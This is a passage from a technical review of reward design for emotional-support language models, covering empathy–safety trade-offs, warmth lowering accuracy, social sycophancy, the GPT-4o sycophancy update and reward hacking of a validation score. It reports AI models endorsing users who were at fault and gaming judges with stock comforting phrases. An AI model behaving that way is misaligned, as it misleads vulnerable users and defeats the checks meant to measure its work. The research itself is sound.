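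However, the model trained on empathy alone was still safer than the untrained model, ranking fourth of the seven on safety. Focusing on empathy made the gain in safety smaller, which is less alarming than the percentages alone suggest.

The comparison also relies entirely on GPT-5 for both the training preferences and the test judgements. Six licensed clinicians compared 100 pairs of replies, but these came from the untrained model and a later model trained on all six criteria. The clinicians preferred the trained model on every criterion, though by a smaller margin on safety. Leaving out ties, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians' majority on safety 71.6% of the time, while a single clinician agreed with the majority of the others 80.0% of the time.

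Training on more criteria seems to have reduced the safety gain. In direct comparisons, the MODPO model trained on empathy and safety beat the untrained model on safety 69.8% to 29.7%. In a smaller tournament, the model trained on all six criteria averaged a 52.3% safety win rate and the untrained model averaged 46.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Beikzadeh and colleagues attribute this to optimisation pressure being spread over more objectives.

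They also write that including safety in the objective ensures that models can't score better on patient preferences by compromising safety. A weighted objective can't ensure this without a minimum safety score or another constraint.

### Attunement and the client's goal

A supportive conversation can also have a purpose that comfort may undermine. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor helps a client who is unsure about making a change, such as drinking less. When the client argues against changing, the counsellor should acknowledge that view and still keep the possibility of change open. The counsellor can fail by dropping the goal to keep the client comfortable, or by confronting the client with arguments and orders.

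Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, tested whether DPO could teach a model to avoid both capitulating to and confronting a client who resists change. They found 452 such moments of resistance in counselling transcripts and collected good and bad replies to them. In every training pair, the preferred reply handled the resistance well. The rejected replies capitulated in one version of the training data, confronted the client in another, and were a mix of the two in others.

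A judge then compared each trained model's replies with those of its untrained original at 142 moments held out from training. It judged goal persistence (which reply better kept the client's goal alive) and relational attunement (which better respected the client's autonomy). A win rate of 50% means no difference from the original. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Change to the model | Persistence | Attunement |
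|---|---|---|
| Trained against capitulation | 52% | 53% |
| Trained against both failures equally | 42% | 58% |
| Trained against confrontation | 40% | 61% |
| No training, one added instruction | 45% | 81% |

Training against confrontation made the model more attuned and less persistent. Persistence also fell to 39% on Qwen2.5-7B and 38% on Llama-3.1-8B. Attunement rose to 55% on Llama but showed no measurable gain on Qwen2.5, where it stayed at 51%. The Qwen2.5 result is therefore not a trade-off between the two, because the untrained model was more persistent and about as attuned.

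Training against capitulation changed little, probably because the untrained models capitulated in only 3% to 8.5% of sampled replies. They confronted the client in 24% to 60%. For Qwen2.5, the researchers could build only 20 training pairs with capitulating replies, so the lack of effect there is weak evidence about what a larger set would do.

In one exchange, training Qwen3 against confrontation stopped it from arguing but also removed a justified warning. A client said that they didn't drink many beers in a row, only five or six over a whole evening. The original model replied that this can still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about it. The trained model replied "That's a good point" and agreed that the way someone drinks matters more than the total. Across the test, the share of Qwen3's replies with directive phrases such as "you should" or "have you considered" fell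 from 31.0% to 22.1%.

Chen and colleagues changed the mixture of rejected replies in five steps and describe the results as a frontier on which greater attunement always comes with some loss of persistence. But the last row of their table lies outside that frontier. It shows the untrained model with one extra sentence in its prompt, telling it to respect the client's position and keep the session's direction open. This model was far more attuned than any of the trained models in the table and at least as persistent as the one trained against confrontation. The sweep therefore shows the limits of this training method, and much of the loss was avoidable. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the loss comes from the optimisation and not from attunement. When they loosened the tie to the starting model by lowering β from 0.5 to 0.05, persistence dropped from 40% to 26% while attunement rose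 from 61% to 73%.

The loss of persistence was also subtle. On an absolute scale from 0 to 3, Qwen3's persistence stayed at 2.92 after training against confrontation, and its attunement rose from 2.25 to 2.39. The judge detected the lower persistence only when comparing replies side by side. Human coders with counselling training hardly agreed when rating the persistence of single replies (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In direct comparisons, the coders' majority choice on persistence matched the judge's in 76% of the cases where both picked a winner.

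Chen and colleagues limit their claim to motivational interviewing, where persistence is legitimate because the client chose the goal. The user who wants to resign hasn't asked anyone to talk them out of it. Still, reply B's suggestion to wait a day is a mild push, and a validation judge that marks down every push would train the policy to omit such suggestions. To prevent this, the judge has to distinguish a suggestion the user is free to ignore from an order.

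### Warmth and accuracy

The best-known evidence about accuracy comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute. The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer, with more empathy, validating language and informal phrasing. They told GPT-4o to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then retrained five models from 2024, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten replies, without using any reward.

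The researchers asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4% to 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The researchers modified some questions by adding a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or what was at stake, or by adding a false belief about the answer. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was in several of these conditions, after adjusting statistically for differences between models and tasks.

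| Question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 7.4 percentage points |
| User expresses an emotion | 8.9 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User defers to the model | 5.2 |
| User states a false belief | 11 |
| User states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

Many users of a support model are likely to be sad, so the 11.9-point gap may matter more than the average. Suppose the user who wants to resign adds that they can claim unemployment benefit straight away. In many places, people who resign lose that benefit or have to wait for it. A warm reply that doesn't correct the mistake could cost this user a lot of money.

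The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example of such a failure. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945, an original model said that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version called the question an "intriguing piece of history" and said that declassified documents supported the idea of an escape.

Reports of the size of the effect vary, partly because they mix percentage points with percentages. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 27.4%, an increase of 7.4 percentage points, it makes 37% more errors and its accuracy falls by 9%. Ibrahim and colleagues report an average relative increase in errors of 60.3%, which is raised by tasks that had few errors to begin with. Their abstract also gives increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, although the averages for the four tasks range from 4.9 to 8.6. The larger figures presumably describe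 particular models and conditions. In a summary for the institute, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which is a third measure, the relative fall in accuracy.

To test whether any retraining would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, depending on the model and condition. The warm models' shorter replies explained little of the gap, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

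Using a system prompt to ask three of the original models to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than retraining. But when users stated false beliefs, performance still fell by up to 14 points on Qwen-32B and 12 on Llama-70B.

### From warm rewrites to an empathy reward

These results might seem to show that an empathy term in a composite reward will make a support model less accurate. That conclusion depends on several premises:

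1. Models trained on warm replies became less accurate.
2. The warmth caused the loss, and retraining alone would not have.
3. An empathy term rewards the same kind of warmth.
4. Reinforcement learning on that term has the same side effects as imitating warm replies.
5. Nothing else in the reward or the training data prevents the loss.

The Oxford results support the first premise well for the models tested, but each of the others is open to doubt.

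#### Warmth or retraining

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the claim that warmth caused the loss. The researchers rebuilt the Oxford training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters. One version of each model learned from warm rewrites, and another from the original ChatGPT replies.

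Scores fell by about the same amount whether the models were trained on the original replies or the warm rewrites. Averaged over the three models, training on the original replies lowered scores by 7 percentage points on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 7 on trivia (TriviaQA) and 5 on medical questions (MedQA). Training on the warm rewrites lowered them by 6, 7 and 5. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the drop is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

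This is a serious objection, but it doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models kept their accuracy after training on the same conversations as the warm ones. Model size may be part of the answer. The smallest cold model had 32 billion parameters, and small models may lose more knowledge in any retraining. Consistent with this, the smallest warm model, Llama-8B, was the only one that got clearly worse on a broad test of knowledge, losing 8.6 points.

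A second experiment by Shi and colleagues reduced the mismatch by drawing 4,803 training examples from tasks similar to the tests. Uniformly warm replies now lowered scores by at most 3 points on any of the three factual tests. They lowered scores more on a test of honesty under pressure, which checks whether a model contradicts the answer it otherwise gives when a prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. Honesty scores fell from 50% to 27% on Llama, from 31% to 22% on Qwen3 and from 68% to 55% on DeepSeek-R1. When the tone varied with the task (direct for mathematics, for example, and warm for emotional support), the honesty scores were 42% on Llama, 51% on Qwen3 and 62% on DeepSeek-R1.

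So warm training may leave a model's knowledge intact but make its answers less consistent with that knowledge. That would fit the Oxford finding that false beliefs widened the gap. But the honesty score comes from only 125 questions and is erratic. In the first experiment, for example, Qwen3's score rose by 32 points after training on the original ChatGPT replies.

#### What the empathy term rewards

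The warm rewrites combined empathy with chattiness, reassurance and the manner of a close friend. An empathy term doesn't have to reward all of these. For example, a judge can give full marks for validation to a reply that explains why the user's hurt makes sense and then corrects a mistake about unemployment benefit. The Oxford result therefore applies most directly to empathy scores that mainly measure a friendly tone, and less to scores for understanding, such as PERM's score for the policy's private analysis of the user.

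If a simulated user's emotion drops whenever the policy corrects them, a score based on that emotion also penalizes accuracy, however warmly the correction is worded.

#### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on PERM's composite reward, with a different model as the judge. This is the closest available test of whether an empathy reward harms accuracy.

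| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling replies (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Mathematics | 87% | 87% |
| Coding | 45% | 49% |
| Medical questions | 61% | 63% |
| Common misconceptions | 77% | 77% |
| Trivia | 35% | 29% |
| Honesty under pressure | 26% | 20% |

Empathy rose and most abilities held up, but scores on the trivia and honesty tests each fell by about 6 points. These results come from one training run of one model. The trivia test requires an exact match, so a correct answer in different words can count as wrong, and 6 points on the honesty test is only seven or eight answers. Some loss of accuracy is plausible, but these results don't show that it is large or general.

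Wang and colleagues likewise found that performance on mathematics and coding hardly changed when they trained a model on a simulated user's emotion. Such results suggest that the model keeps its general abilities, but they don't show whether it stays accurate in emotional conversations, because mathematics benchmarks don't include users who are sad or hope for a particular answer. The Oxford warm models also did about as well as the originals on mathematics, but they made more mistakes about medicine and conspiracy theories.

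#### Accuracy with a distressed user

To test accuracy in emotional conversations, Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 questions from ten benchmarks. They gave these questions to Llama and DeepSeek models before and after the second kind of warm training. If warmth made models especially unreliable with emotional users, the added sentences should have reduced accuracy more in the warm models than in the original ones.

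Emotional sentences mostly did not reduce the warm models' accuracy more than the untrained models'. On trivia, the untrained Llama 4 lost 4 points and the warm one lost 5, while the untrained DeepSeek lost 4 and the warm one lost 1. On medical reasoning, the untrained Llama lost 14 points and the warm one only 4, partly because the untrained model sometimes referred the user to crisis support without answering the question. Emotional sentences increased honesty under pressure in every model.

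This conflicts with the Oxford finding about sadness, but differences between the two experiments could explain why. The later experiment trained its warm models on questions similar to those in its tests, and many of the tests were multiple choice, while the Oxford models wrote free answers. A support model is closer to the Oxford models in both respects, because it answers in its own words and usually trains on conversations with few checkable facts. The risk to distressed users is therefore still worth taking seriously, but it depends on how the model was trained to be warm.

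#### Evidence from 2026 models

None of these experiments retrained a model released in 2026. The closest evidence on current models comes from prompting. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in ten-turn conversations in which a simulated user put pressure on them. A judge scored separately whether the model gave in to the user without good reason (a sycophancy failure) and whether it ignored or distorted the user's feelings or overrode their choices (a validation failure). The table gives the share of conversations with each failure for two of the models under three system prompts.

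| Model | System prompt | Sycophancy failures | Validation failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| | Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6-Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| | Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Asking for accuracy made all eight models less sycophantic, but validation failures also rose in all eight, significantly in five. So asking for accuracy can also reduce empathy, and this conflict has not disappeared with stronger models.

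Compared with the ordinary prompt, the third prompt reduced both kinds of failure for Gemini, so much of the conflict was avoidable. There was still a trade-off between the other two prompts. Asking Gemini for accuracy and warmth, rather than accuracy alone, reduced validation failures by 40.9 points but increased sycophancy failures by 17.5 points. Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the third prompt by hand to do well on their own criteria, so its advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

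#### Protecting accuracy during training

If the warm replies in a model's training data always go to pleasant users whose requests the assistant grants, the model can learn compliance along with warmth. Examples in which the assistant responds warmly to a disagreeable user and calms the situation can weaken this link. Models trained on such examples stay warm and resist misuse better than models trained on ordinary warm rewrites. This result doesn't show that the same data would preserve factual accuracy.

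For reward-based training, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together. That seems sensible, but adding an accuracy score may not be enough. The bystander score in the PERM reward already included a judgement of accuracy, and scores on trivia and honesty still fell. Shi and colleagues point out that the judge did not check replies against a reference answer.

The training conversations probably mattered as well, because they were about short personal situations, most of which raise few factual questions. If none of the replies in a group makes a factual claim, the accuracy component has almost no effective weight. For accuracy to influence training, a designer would need conversations in which a distressed user is wrong about something that matters, such as unemployment benefit, and a judge that can recognize the right answer.

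## When validation becomes agreement

A judge given the rules on unemployment benefit can catch mistakes about them, but people often ask a support model about things nobody can look up, such as whether they treated a friend unfairly. The model can then be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users against their own interest, without getting any facts wrong. In these cases, a term intended to reward acknowledging someone's feelings can also reward endorsing what they believe or did.

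### Protecting the user's self-image

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem, built around the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A reply can protect a user's face by affirming them or by not challenging them. Cheng and colleagues call doing this to excess social sycophancy. A model can validate a user's perspective even when this does harm, give vague suggestions where the user needs clear guidance, accept a doubtful premise, or side with whichever party to a conflict is asking.

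GPT-4o labels the tested model's replies, and replies that people wrote to the same messages, as validating or not. The validation sycophancy score is the model's rate of validation minus the human rate, so zero means that the model validates as often as people do.

Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 answered 3,027 requests for advice and validated the user in 72% of replies on average, compared with 22% for people. The models also avoided direct guidance more often (84% against 21%) and accepted the user's framing more often (88% against 60%). The benchmark includes 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Even when the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, the models validated the poster 50 percentage points more often than human commenters did.

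These figures don't show that the models validated too much, because strangers on the internet may well validate less than a good supporter would. One reply that Cheng and colleagues list as sycophantic tells a mother that it is "completely normal" to find making friends awkward, which most therapists would call ordinary validation. Pulipaka and colleagues object to the benchmark because it can count justified warmth as a failure.

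The test of moral sycophancy is harder to dismiss, because no moral standard supports clearing both sides of a conflict in which one clearly wronged the other. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each conflict from the other party's side. When asked only for a verdict, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the pairs, with rates ranging from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B.

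Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Telling GPT-4o to be less validating when appropriate raised its validation score on the advice requests from 0.56 to 0.71. Rewriting the user's message in the third person lowered the score to 0.45. Training Llama-3-8B with DPO to validate only where people had done so overcorrected. Its score fell from 0.59 to −0.12, which means it validated less often than people did, but it still accepted the user's framing almost as readily as before.

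### Comfort and endorsement as separate scores

A reward could avoid this overcorrection by scoring comfort and endorsement separately. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that the two are separable. GPT-5.6 answered 2,991 Reddit posts three times each, once with no instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two judges then scored how much each reply soothed the person, offered another way of seeing the situation, and endorsed the person's account of causes and blame.

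Soothing and endorsing were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The friend and therapist personas both soothed more than the default, by 0.35 and 0.48 standard deviations respectively. The friend also endorsed more (by 0.21), but the therapist endorsed slightly less (by 0.10), so a model can become more comforting without agreeing more.

People without clinical training have trouble telling validation from agreement. When 94 adults rated some of the replies, their majority votes caught only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both marked. The annotators themselves agreed only moderately about endorsement, so their labels are a somewhat unreliable reference. The adults also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people consistently associated sycophancy with empathy. A reward model trained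 on ordinary users' preferences could easily learn to treat sycophancy and empathy as one quality.

A rubric written by a language model can contain the same mistake. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, for rubrics that reward values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised replies that "challenge the user's position", so it would score agreement with a user's opinions as support.

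They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using one rubric per run, on 20 such rubrics and 20 that prioritised the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the first set agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages on average, against 36.9% for the second set and 37.9% for a neutral judge. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points. These effects are small, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap went in either direction. Still, the average gap for the original 20 values grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000.

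### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case of a reward pushing a widely used model towards agreement, the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

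The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably made this worse, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

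The four replies to the user who wants to resign show how this could happen. With equal weights on relevance, validation and helpfulness, B (which suggests waiting a day) gets 0.73 and A (which supports resigning tonight) gets 0.67. Suppose the designer adds a fourth component that predicts the user's rating, and it gives A 0.9 and B 0.6. With all four weighted equally, A gets 0.725 and B gets 0.70. The new component puts A first, even though the original three scores and their weights relative to one another haven't changed.

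OpenAI's tests before release didn't reveal the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. That test relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it could miss the same problems as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the positive user data, a decision it later called wrong.

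OpenAI didn't disclose the reward weights before or after the change, what the primary signal measured, how many other signals there were, or how much the model's rate of agreement rose. It also reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. The case shows that a model trained on several reward signals can become sycophantic without its developer noticing, but it is weak evidence about which signal was responsible.

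### Changing the mix of simulated users

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, ran the kind of controlled experiment that OpenAI's account lacks. They used RLVER's simulated users and its emotion reward. By their count, 24.6% of these users secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong. (This must be a broader category than the 66 of 500 users whose listed intention is to hear that they were not at fault.)

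They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 100 steps and varied only the share of these validation-seeking users (0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%). The policy was not told what a user wanted. They ran the training three times at each share except 12%, which they ran once.

The test used 1,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, half of them by people the forum had judged to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement only if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two judge models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labelled the replies without being told which model had written them. On the 132 replies where two human annotators agreed, the judges matched them at least 96% of the time. They also rarely mistook warmth for endorsement, mislabelling only 7 of 52 warm replies that named the poster's fault.

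The model endorsed 34% of at-fault posters before training, as judged by Qwen. After training without validation-seeking users, the rate was 34% to 36%. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in the training mix, the rate rose by about 3 points as judged by Qwen and 4 as judged by Gemma.

There are two ways this could happen. The model might have become worse at telling who was at fault, or it might have become readier to endorse everyone. Zhang and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. If H is the share of not-at-fault posters that the model endorses and F is the share of at-fault posters, then

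discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A lower criterion means that the model endorses more readily. Before training, H was 61% and F was 34%, which gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about 0.07.

Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12, according to the Qwen judge's labels. Applied to the starting model, these changes would raise endorsement of at-fault posters from 34% to about 50%, and of the others from 61% to about 79%. The model endorsed both groups more readily but still distinguished between them at least as well as before.

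### Why asking for honesty doesn't help

Some test posts ended with a request such as "Please be honest with me". In the models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11.1 points when they made such a request and by 12.7 points when they added nothing, a difference that could be chance. The requests had made little difference to the starting model either. It endorsed people who made them at most 4 points less often, so there was little effect for training to remove.

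The reason for the spread seems to be that the policy couldn't identify the validation-seekers. A user's first message gave only a weak hint of their goal. A policy in that position does best by choosing whatever works on average. Suppose that endorsing a user raises the reward by 0.30 if they want validation and lowers it by 0.02 if they don't. With a quarter of users wanting validation, endorsing everyone gains 0.25 × 0.30 − 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.06 on average. (These numbers are invented, but the real cost of endorsing other users was probably small too, since training without validation-seekers didn't make the model more critical.)

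GRPO's sampling of replies made this worse. The policy rarely challenged the user in any of the conversations within a group, so the reward could rarely reflect some users' preference for being challenged. During training, endorsement of users who wanted to reflect on or analyse their situation rose from 71% to 92%.

The policy behaved very differently when Zhang and colleagues gave it each user's goal during training. It endorsed users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault users with other goals less often than the starting model did. This supports the explanation but doesn't solve the problem, because the policy's verdicts depended on the stated goal and its endorsements still tracked fault no better than before training.

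### Why the emotion score is not the main cause

Models trained with more validation-seekers also drifted further from the starting model, so the drift itself might have raised endorsement. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing models that had drifted equally far, as measured by KL divergence. Endorsement still rose with the share of validation-seekers, and it changed by no more than 3 points in any model trained without them, however far that model had drifted.

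They also replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation from 1 to 10. The judge had access to neither the user's hidden goal nor the emotion score, and its rubric didn't mention agreement. Under this rating, endorsement for at-fault posters who asked for honesty was 13.1 points higher after training with 50% validation-seekers than after training with none. Under the emotion score, the gap was 17.4 points. Without validation-seekers, neither reward raised endorsement noticeably.

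Replacing the emotion score with a general quality score, or giving it a lower weight beside one, would probably not solve the problem. The judge had access to the user's reactions in the conversation, and its ratings correlated strongly with the emotion score (0.76). If users cheer up when the policy takes their side, a judge rating conversation quality will tend to reward that. The mix of users therefore acts as a weight on agreement that doesn't appear in the reward formula. A judge given only the policy's replies might have behaved differently, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one.

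The experiment mostly used one small model and one simulator, and the effect depends on that simulator responding positively to endorsement. A test on Llama-3.1-8B with 50% validation-seekers gave a similar rise of about 20 points, but one Llama run without any validation-seekers also rose by 6 points. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of six published empathetic models endorsed them more than their starting models did. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that two particular models would show this increase, but only one clearly did.

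The usual benchmarks did not detect the change. ELEPHANT's validation score didn't rise, because it counts most warm replies as validating even when they also name the poster's fault. EQ-Bench 3 scores showed no relation to the share of validation-seekers. All these tests measure responses to single messages or to unrelated scenarios. In ten-turn conversations with 2026 models, Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of sycophantic failures came after the first reply, most often because the model gave up a sound position when the user insisted.

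### Penalising agreement

An obvious remedy is to subtract something from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how large this penalty needs to be. They begin with the conditions under which training makes a model more agreeable. If training moves the policy only a little, the change in its rate of agreement on a given message is approximately

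(1/β) × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing replies − mean reward of correcting replies)

where p is the starting model's rate of agreement and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Agreement therefore rises if agreeing replies earn more on average, even when the single best reply disagrees.

This is why equal weights encourage A even though B has the highest reward. If only A counts as agreeing with the user's mistake, and the starting model writes all four replies equally often, the reward for agreeing is 0.67 and the average reward for correcting is 0.56.

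Shapira and colleagues measured this gap for factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

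The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = β × log(m1 / m0)

or zero if this is negative. Here m1 is the average of exp(reward/β) over the agreeing replies, and m0 is the same average over the correcting ones. When training changes the policy only slightly, λ is close to the difference in mean reward. In the example it is 0.11. Subtracting this from A's reward makes A's advantage exactly zero, so training no longer encourages it. With weights of 0.2 for relevance, 0.6 for validation and 0.2 for helpfulness, the penalty would have to be 0.24. A designer who raises the weight on validation may therefore need a larger penalty as well.

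Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the outcome of training as little as possible while keeping agreement from rising, but they didn't train a model with it. The penalty only holds agreement at its starting level, so a model that already endorses 34% of people at fault could continue to do so. The designer also needs a way to tell when a user is mistaken and when a reply agrees, and agreement is difficult to detect when it is only implied.

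The penalties Zhang and colleagues tried were unreliable. One applied when the model endorsed users who wanted to reflect on or analyse their situation. It lowered endorsement in one run, raised it in another and had mixed effects in a third. Another applied only when the user was at fault. It removed the extra endorsement in one run, reduced it in a second and had no effect in a third. They didn't try the penalty Shapira and colleagues derived.

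A reward function can also easily penalise the wrong thing. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a "sycophancy penalty" that lowers the reward when the emotional tone of a reply is too similar to the user's. This penalty would discourage a sad, careful reply that acknowledges the user's hurt, but might miss cheerful agreement such as "Great idea, quit tonight!"

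Even a penalty aimed at agreement can be hard to evaluate. A Stanford student project subtracted a judge's sycophancy score from the reward for multiple-choice questions. That score fell by 4 to 7 points out of 100, but a measure of sycophancy taken from the model's internal activations rose slightly. The project couldn't establish which measure was right, but a fall in the penalised score alone doesn't show that the penalty worked.

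### Comparing replies and consulting other people

Some methods directly reward a model for holding a sound position. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) record how a model answers a question when the user applies no pressure, then train it on versions in which the user claims authority and asserts an opinion. The reward has five weighted terms and is higher for replies that keep to the original answer, follow the evidence supplied and avoid vague agreement. On one outside test, this reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points. The training covered factual questions and opinions but not distress. For emotional support, the comparison with the original answer would have to allow the reply's tone, but not its position, to change with the user's feelings.

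*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes into account the other people whom the advice would affect. A frozen copy of the model identifies these people, plays three of them and the user, and judges whether each would veto a candidate reply. Training then favours replies that nobody vetoes over those that somebody does. For Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of at-fault posters whom the model cleared from 75.0% to 34.1%, but the model also blamed more of the posters who had done nothing wrong. The method seems best suited to conflicts, because when a rash decision mainly hurts the user, there are fewer other people to object.

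### When people want comfort

Many people come to a support model for comfort and would find correction unhelpful or even cruel. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users blamed constant validation for bad decisions, while others valued it as emotional support in hard times. One user, a self-described mental wellness practitioner, saw it as healing for people with severe depression or trauma. This preference shouldn't be dismissed as a taste for flattery.

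Designers can accommodate that wish by changing how much advice a reply needs to score well, without rewarding endorsement. Suppose the user who wants to resign adds that they don't want advice and just need someone to listen. The policy drafts a new reply, F: "Being shut out again must really hurt, and I can see why it left you feeling worthless. I'm here if you want to talk about it." F scores 0.8 for relevance, 0.9 for validation and only 0.2 for helpfulness. Under equal weights it gets 0.63, below even A.

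Because the user has asked for no advice, the designer could leave helpfulness out and subtract 0.2 for endorsing the decision. F then scores 0.85, B 0.70 and A 0.65, so the most comforting reply ranks first, and it doesn't tell the user to resign.

A user may take silence for approval. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a model to stay neutral and gave it a message from someone who had cheated on their girlfriend. It replied that the person's feelings were valid and didn't discuss the cheating. A reply that only comforts seems fine when little depends on it, but this user plans to resign tonight, so the reward should probably also require the reply to leave the decision open. F could do that by adding "You don't have to decide anything tonight", which is also comforting.

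## Reward hacking inside a component

Reply F gets its validation score by responding to what the user wrote. A policy might get the same score more easily through what researchers call reward hacking, by opening every reply with a phrase that raises the judge's score without comforting the user.

Suppose the policy adds "It makes complete sense that you feel this way" to the start of reply C, the dry practical advice, and the judge raises C's validation score from 0.1 to 0.5. With equal weights on relevance, validation and helpfulness, C's reward rises from 0.60 to 0.73, level with B. C gets the same reward whether the phrase comforts the user, which improves the reply, or the user skips it as boilerplate, in which case the policy has hacked the score.

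Changing the weights can settle a trade-off, where the gain in one quality is real, but it can't fix a hacked score. A lower weight on validation would reduce the reward for real comfort as well as for the stock phrase.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a score unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all possible policies, an imperfect score almost never has this property unless it is constant. A designer therefore can't expect a validation score to be unhackable, and has to ask whether training will find the policies that exploit it.

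*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a result as reward hacking only if the trained policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. By that standard, a policy that improves a lot and then loses half of its gain hasn't hacked its reward. Most of the experiments below use a looser test, which is whether an independent score falls while the training score keeps rising.

### A counselling model that learned habits

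The clearest example from emotional support is the counselling model of Baldo and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for clinical appropriateness, then trained it to write the next reply in real, anonymised counselling conversations. In the first run, the only reward was the score from their reward model, which predicts psychologists' preferences.

The independent score came from *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of simulated counselling designed with clinical psychologists. One language model plays a patient with a detailed life history, the model being tested plays the counsellor, and a judge rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five axes. For pairs of models that had talked to the same simulated patient, the original judge's ranking matched the psychologists' average ranking 67% of the time. Individual psychologists' rankings matched the average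 of their colleagues' 59% to 68% of the time, so the judge was about as reliable as a single psychologist.

The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the last step. The table compares the best checkpoint with the average over the last quarter of training.

| Axis | What it rates | Best checkpoint | Steps 150–200 |
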